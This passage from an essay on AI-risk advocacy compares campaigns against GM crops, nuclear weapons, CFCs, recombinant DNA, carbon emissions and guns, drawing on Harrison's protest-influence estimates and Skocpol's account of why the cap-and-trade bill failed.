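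These disputes also bear on a common objection to AI advocacy, that nobody can hold back a useful technology. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that valuable technologies nearly always spread, whatever governments try.

### Harrison's estimates

Charlie Harrison tried to test that claim in 2023, during a summer research project with the Existential Risk Alliance. He picked six technologies that resembled AI in who was pushing them forward and why others wanted to restrain them. After two to five hours of reading on each, he estimated how much protest had raised the chance of various outcomes.

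| Technology | Outcome | Estimated influence of protest |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | Tougher British emissions targets, 2019 | 40–70% |
| Geoengineering | Harvard calls off SCoPEx, a test flight for dimming sunlight | 30–60% |
| Geoengineering | British researchers cancel SPICE, a similar experiment | 10–30% |
| GM crops | Europe stops approving new ones, late 1990s | 30–50% |
| Nuclear weapons | Reagan moves towards the nuclear freeze | 20–40% |
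| Nuclear weapons | Later arms treaties | 5–15% |
| Nuclear weapons | Kazakhstan gives up its arsenal | 5–15% |
| Nuclear weapons | Sweden abandons its programme | 1–15% |
| Nuclear power | Germany's phase-out | 10–30% |
| CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | National bans, late 1970s | 5–25% |
| CFCs | Stricter international rules from 1990 | 1–10% |

Each figure is meant to be a difference between two probabilities:

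*influence = chance of the outcome with the protests − chance of the outcome without them*

If Reagan had a 60% chance of changing course with the protests and a 30% chance without them, the protests' influence was 30 percentage points. Harrison originally subtracted the chance without protests from 100%, which would give 70 points here. Harrison corrected the definition after a reader pointed out that an event can happen without having been certain to happen, but ranges originally based on the wrong formula may still be too high.

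Nobody can observe either probability, so the figures are educated guesses. Harrison disclosed that he had joined AI protests, and he asked readers to tell him what he had missed. He got at least one date wrong, since Indigenous and environmental groups wrote to oppose the SCoPEx flight in February 2021, not 2022. He also looked for cases where somebody had restrained a technology, so his review shares the problem of learning only from successes.

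The pattern in the table is probably more useful than the numbers. Harrison rates protest highest for one country's targets and one university's experiment, and at 15% or less for both international outcomes. Advocates on AI catastrophe need an international outcome more than almost any other campaigners do.

One commenter objected that AI is more like railways than CFCs, because companies expect enormous profits from it and governments think they will fall behind without it. The commenter thought policymakers would see AI as similar to CFCs only when scientists clearly agree that it could kill everyone. Harrison replied that the opponents in his cases had been rich too. German energy companies, for instance, stood to gain about €73 billion from a 2010 law that let their nuclear plants run for longer, but lost that gain after the Fukushima disaster the next year. Harrison accepted, however,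 that AI matters more strategically than his other cases.

His reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now. He thought then that biotechnology companies had outspent the AI lobby, putting more than $140 million into US lobbying between 1998 and 2003. Since then, Leading the Future alone has launched with commitments on a similar scale.

The railway comparison offers some encouragement, because campaigners did win safety laws. In 1893 Congress required American trains to have automatic couplers and better brakes. But by then the old couplers had killed or maimed thousands of workers, and advocates who want to prevent extinction can't wait for that kind of evidence.

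### GM crops

Harrison's other study, on European protests against GM crops, is much more thorough. He read for 70 to 80 hours and surveyed six historians.

In the mid-1980s most Europeans didn't know what GM technology was. GM crops reached Europe in March 1996, the same month the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep. Neither mad cow disease nor the cloning involved GM food, but newspapers became more hostile to it and activists stepped up their protests. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

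The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other big chains followed within about a year. In June 1999 five governments said they would block new GM approvals, and approvals did not resume until 2004. Monsanto, the best-known GM company, had spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign.

The protests were small. Harrison found none from the late 1990s with tens of thousands of people, though activists dressed as superheroes got plenty of coverage by occupying a Monsanto office. PauseAI can take some comfort from that, and from the fact that GM food had not made anyone ill. But Europe had just been through the BSE crisis, after officials had said for years that beef was safe, and that scandal was probably a support factor. AI's nearest equivalent may be social media, if parents conclude that governments failed to protect their children from it.

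AI advocacy lacks other support factors that the campaign against GM food had. GM food offered shoppers very little, so they lost almost nothing by refusing it, and supermarkets could easily find other ingredients. By contrast, millions of people like using chatbots. Green parties were in government in France and Germany, and each country could act without waiting for the rest. In 2023 Harrison thought the lack of political allies was the main obstacle to an AI pause. A few American politicians have since called for a pause, but they don't control the government.

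Opponents of GM crops could also succeed in Europe alone. By 2018 European farmers were growing fewer than 100,000 hectares of GM crops, while American farmers grew more than 70 million. European campaigners could accept that because a field in Iowa did them no harm, but a superintelligent system in Iowa could harm Europeans as easily as one in France.

GM food also turned out to be safe, as far as scientists can tell, and Harrison agrees that Europe regulated it too heavily. Campaigners can apparently win without good evidence, which may encourage some AI advocates, but their opponents can do the same.

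### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The demand was easy to understand, and it didn't ask either country to disarm first. In June 1982 up to a million people marched for it in New York. Voters in nine states backed it, and the House of Representatives endorsed it in 1983.

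Reagan first suggested that the Soviets were manipulating the protesters, then told the protesters "I'm with you". In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained a big issue, perhaps he should visit the Soviet leader and propose getting rid of all nuclear weapons.

The freeze never happened. The Senate rejected it, and Reagan won 49 states in 1984. Three years later he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. But by then Mikhail Gorbachev was running the Soviet Union and wanted a deal, and he may have mattered more than the American protesters, so Harrison's lower estimate for the treaties seems right.

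This is the closest precedent for an AI halt in one respect, because each side feared that the other would cheat or pull ahead. The campaigners were also trying to prevent something that had never happened, a war between two countries with thousands of nuclear weapons each. But people already knew what a single bomb could do, and survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still alive to describe it. In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and Reagan wrote in his diary that it had depressed him. A film about a rogue AI would have to convince viewers that the threat was real before it could frighten them in the same way.

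Nuclear arms treaties were also easier to verify. Satellites could count missile silos, although they couldn't see everything, and governments owned the weapons. An AI treaty would have to cover private companies and software that anyone can copy.

The nuclear freeze campaigners did not win a freeze, but they may have gained something valuable. A president who starts negotiating has done much of what an anti-nuclear protester wants, whereas marriage advocates would have considered a civil union a half-measure.

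### Ozone

CFCs were cheap gases that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the gases would drift upwards and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had observed any damage yet. Environmental groups publicised the theory, many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and by 1978 the government had banned CFCs in most of them. Because the government acted on a forecast, the ban is one of the most hopeful precedents for AI advocates.

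Wider action took longer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to cut CFCs by half, before scientists had settled what caused the hole. Later agreements turned the cut into a phase-out, and every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty.

DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, had opposed regulation for years. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. By then it expected more regulation in the United States and was well placed to sell the substitutes so, as with Philip Morris, campaigners didn't need the company to be sorry.

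Like DuPont, AI companies have asked for rules, and they are few and easy to identify. But DuPont could sell the same customers something else. A company that gave up building superintelligence would have no safer product of equal value to offer, unless narrower systems turned out to be nearly as profitable.

The American government also had a good reason to act alone. Harrison cites an estimate that following the Montreal rules would have brought the United States about $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country had joined. By contrast, most governments now believe that stopping AI alone would be costly and achieve little. If they came to believe that their own companies' systems endangered their citizens more than a rival's lead did, a treaty would become much easier. Changing their minds would probably take the scientific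 agreement that the commenter asked for.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which made refusing to join expensive. This provision may be worth copying however the science of AI risk develops. An AI treaty could restrict non-members' access to advanced chips, since so few companies can make them.

### Recombinant DNA

The best precedent for worried AI insiders comes from molecular biology. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared that somebody might accidentally create a bacterium that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. Several of them wanted to do this research themselves, so they were delaying their own work, though only by a few months. As far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere complied.

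In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the danger of each experiment, and to avoid a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued similar rules in 1976. It relaxed them over the next few years as no accidents happened.

Berg's group stopped work before discussing the rules. The AI employees who signed the July 2026 letter kept working and asked governments to make a later slowdown possible. The Future of Life Institute's 2017 meeting on AI at Asilomar produced 23 principles but didn't require anyone to stop work.

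The difference probably has more to do with money than character. In 1974 genetic engineering was a small academic field. Its main funder could enforce rules through grants, and hardly any companies were waiting for the results. Genentech, the first big genetic engineering company, started in 1976. Harrison draws a similar conclusion from the Harvard geoengineering flight. Universities give way to pressure more easily than corporations do, so the best time to protest about AI may have been the 2010s, when universities did more of the important research.

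Asilomar also worked partly by keeping outsiders out. Congress considered regulating the research in 1977 but never passed a law, and the scientists mostly continued to regulate themselves. That turned out well because the danger was smaller than they had feared. Asilomar would be a poor model for a technology that was as dangerous as its developers say.

### How American climate campaigners lost

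Of these cases, AI advocates can learn the most from climate, because campaigners lost despite having expert warnings, worried executives and plenty of money.

In 2009 American environmentalists wanted a cap-and-trade law for carbon emissions. The government would limit total emissions, lower the limit over time, and issue permits up to that limit for companies to buy and sell. President George H. W. Bush had signed a similar scheme for acid rain in 1990, and it had cut pollution more cheaply than expected.

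Five large environmental groups joined more than two dozen chief executives in the U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to get the law through Congress. The groups hoped the companies would bring Republican votes. They needed those votes because, as Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) reports, Democrats from states with fossil-fuel reserves reliably opposed limits on carbon. The partnership published its plan in January 2009. A bill based on similar ideas passed the House in June by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate's Democratic leader gave up on it in July 2010, with no Republican senator willing to support any version.

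The political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, argues that the plan was bad from the start. Its backers assumed that Republicans in Congress would follow business, but those Republicans had been moving away from environmental laws for nearly 20 years. In the League of Conservation Voters' ratings of how members of Congress vote, the gap between the parties grew from 29 points out of 100 in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010. Republican voters had moved much less. Think tanks, wealthy donors and the threat of primary challenges were pulling Republican politicians to the right, and a few friendly chief executives couldn't pull them back. One environmentalist told her, "We invested a lot in John McCain", but McCain, the Republican senator who had sponsored earlier climate bills, backed away as well.

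The alliance also constrained the environmental groups more than the companies. A company could help write the bill inside USCAP and still belong to a trade association that lobbied against it. The environmental groups couldn't do the equivalent, because the compromise would fall apart unless they defended it. So they kept making concessions, such as letting polluters have many of their permits for free.

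AI advocates who rely on friendly companies could end up in the same position, because the AI industry also backs both sides. If campaigners spent a year negotiating a bill with Anthropic and OpenAI, either company could withdraw at the end and lose little, but the campaigners would have nothing else to show for the year.

Climate donors spent heavily to reach the public, mostly through advertising. One group spent about $50 million on advertisements with a slogan about better jobs, less pollution and more security. The advertisements rarely explained what the law would do. In May 2009, only 24% of Americans told a pollster they understood what cap and trade meant. Opponents called it "cap and tax" and claimed it would cost each family up to $3,100 a year.

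Skocpol compares the climate campaign with the one for President Obama's health law, which passed in March 2010. A coalition called Health Care for America Now spent $47 million over two years, much less than the climate campaign did. It paid for organisers in dozens of states, and its member groups agreed on a detailed list of aims before Obama took office. The coalition named the insurance companies as the enemy and pressed Democrats in their own districts. Its favourite proposal was a public insurance plan. When Congress wouldn't create one, the coalition dropped that demand and kept pushing for the rest.

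She concludes that climate campaigners need the same kind of network, and a law that gives ordinary families a visible benefit, such as a yearly cheque funded by a carbon tax. She thinks deals with business would still be necessary, but that politicians won't act on them without pressure from their constituents. She is scathing about message testing and thinks campaigners' polls mostly pick up shallow opinions that opponents can safely ignore. If she is right, the AI groups comparing messages about jobs, children and extinction should spend less on testing wording and more on recruiting people who will take the message to their own representatives.

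Other people involved in the fight thought the defeat had been much closer. Joe Romm, a climate blogger, insisted that the bill had 51 votes and that Obama could have forced the Senate to accept a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund suggested that a loss can come from poor execution rather than a bad plan. In Grist's *learning from the cap and trade debate*, Skocpol answers that more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted in April 2009 to rule out the simple majority for climate legislation, which seems to refute Romm's account.

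Her comparison with health care is weaker. Health reform had been a Democratic goal for decades, and it offered insurance to millions of people, while a carbon cap would mainly have raised their bills. Health reform also passed the Senate without any Republican votes, because all 60 members of the Democratic caucus voted for it. Democrats from coal states were never likely to do that for a carbon cap, even with more organising. The health coalition may well have helped in the last few weeks, but the two cases differ in too many ways to show that organisers decided the outcome.

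Later events support part of her argument. In 2022 Congress finally passed a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, by a simple majority with only Democratic votes. It subsidised products such as solar panels and electric cars but did not cap carbon emissions. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, credits the law to organisations that had spent years working on policy details and building relationships with politicians. But in 2025 a Republican Congress repealed many of the subsidies, which shows that a law supported by only one party can be undone after an election.

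The parties are less divided over AI than they were over carbon in 2009, so a deal with Republicans is more plausible than it was for USCAP. Skocpol's account suggests asking Republican politicians and their primary voters directly for their support, instead of assuming that a company can secure it.

### Advice from climate campaigners

*Notes from the other existential risk*, which a climate campaigner published after reading about AI in the summer of 2026, offers five lessons that the climate movement learned late. Two of them agree with other evidence about AI. Climate campaigners relied for years on facts and fear, which left many people feeling helpless, and did better when they talked about daily life. They also expected that a big enough disaster would force governments to act, but floods and heatwaves passed without doing so. The campaigner thinks the same thing happened after the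 break-in at Hugging Face, when shock gave way to arguments about whether it was only a test, and then to other news. The campaigner concludes, much as Social Change Lab does, that a crisis helps only if a movement is there to use it.

A third lesson is that naming a deadline is risky. Climate campaigners treated 1.5°C of warming as a point of no return, although scientists had described many separate thresholds. In 2024 the world had its first full year above that level, and campaigners had to explain why all was not lost. AI advocates who name a year for catastrophe are taking a similar risk. Jacob Coxon's warning about the end of the decade will look foolish in 2031 if nothing has happened, even if the danger is still growing. But AI may really have a point of no return. The 2023 essay treats AI risk as gradual except at the point where a system could escape human control, and adds that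 nobody knows where that point is.

The campaigner also regrets that the climate movement long treated adaptation, such as building flood defences, as surrender. The equivalent for AI would be preparing for harm as well as trying to prevent it. That makes sense for cyberattacks and engineered diseases but doesn't help much with extinction, so advocates who care mainly about extinction have less to learn from this example.

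The lesson about China is the least convincing. Climate campaigners dismissed China as an obstacle, and it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels, so the campaigner hopes it might be just as constructive on AI. But solar panels gave China a product to sell, which restraint on AI would not. The Soviet Union's part in the arms treaties is a better reason for hope, because both sides gave up something they wanted to keep.

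Both pieces also list differences between climate and AI advocacy. A handful of companies lead AI development, whereas climate change has billions of polluters, and slowing AI wouldn't require rebuilding the world's power stations. But AI's supporters say it could cure cancer, and nobody made that claim for coal. Clean energy also became cheaper than dirty energy in many places, so people now choose it out of self-interest. According to the 2023 essay, safe AI is unlikely ever to be more profitable than unsafe AI.

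The essay mainly advises campaigning for the long term, through patient organisations, small early victories and hopeful messages. This advice depends on the author's belief in 2023 that the really serious risks were still some way off.

Another climate campaigner has proposed something more practical. Climate Outreach, a British charity, studies what different kinds of people value and whom they trust, then gives away its findings and trains people to use them. Nobody does quite the same for AI. Doctors or clergy with such training might reach people who wouldn't listen to an AI researcher. Skocpol would presumably also want a plan for which politicians they would visit afterwards.

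### What happened when gun control copied marriage

Gun control is a useful check because Igor Volsky recommended the marriage campaign's methods to that movement. In 2019 he argued in Common Dreams that it lacked a clear goal and a clear strategy. He applied Wolfson's rule of asking for everything and founded a group to demand fewer guns, which he thought other groups were too timid to do.

The next few years went badly for that goal. Americans bought guns in record numbers in 2020. Between 2019 and 2024 the number of states that let people carry a concealed handgun without a permit rose from 16 to 29. In June 2022 the Supreme Court struck down New York's strict rules on carrying guns in public. The movement had its one big national success the same week, when Congress passed its first major gun safety law in almost 30 years, with the votes of 15 Republican senators. This came a month after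 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The law tightened checks on buyers under 21 and paid for state programmes to take guns from dangerous people, but it didn't aim to reduce the number of guns.

This isn't a fair test of Wolfson's method, because most gun-control groups never adopted Volsky's goal and one organisation can't set the direction of a movement. The pandemic and a conservative Supreme Court would also have hindered any strategy.

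But the method suits gun control less well than it suited marriage. A court or legislature could grant same-sex couples the right to marry in one decision, but no single decision can deliver "fewer guns", and nobody can say when there are few enough. Marriage campaigners also argued for extending a constitutional right, which took nothing away from straight couples, whereas gun-control campaigners want to take something away from people who believe the Constitution protects it. AI advocates who seek a halt also want to take something away, because many people already use the technology and investors have paid for it.

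The table compares these campaigns with AI catastrophe advocacy. Campaigns with victims to show were not consistently more successful. Gun control had the most victims and won little, while the campaigns over GM crops and recombinant DNA won more with none. There are too few cases to prove anything, but this is another reason to doubt that the lack of victims is AI advocates' biggest problem. The campaigns that got most of what they wanted had opponents who could give way without losing much.

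| Campaign | Opposing camp | Victims | Demand | Insiders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops in Europe | Monsanto and other seed companies | None from GM food | Fairly bounded: stop approvals | Few | Approvals stopped for years, but only in Europe |
| Nuclear freeze | Reagan's government, at first | From 1945, not from the war people feared | Bounded, but needed Soviet consent | Some former officials and weapons scientists | No freeze, but later treaties |
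| Ozone | CFC makers | Forecast skin cancers | Bounded: phase out named chemicals | DuPont changed sides | A worldwide phase-out |
| Recombinant DNA | None to speak of | None | Bounded: delay listed experiments | Scientists began it and stopped work | A short pause, then safety rules |
| US cap and trade | Fossil-fuel companies and most Republicans | Few that people linked to climate | A cap, but hard to understand | Companies joined, and some hedged | Defeat in the Senate |
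| Gun control since 2019 | Gun groups and most Republicans | Many, and well known | Volsky's "fewer guns" was not bounded | A few former gun executives | One modest federal law, many state defeats |
| AI catastrophe | Still forming | None yet | Disputed | Many warn, and most keep building | Mild state laws so far |
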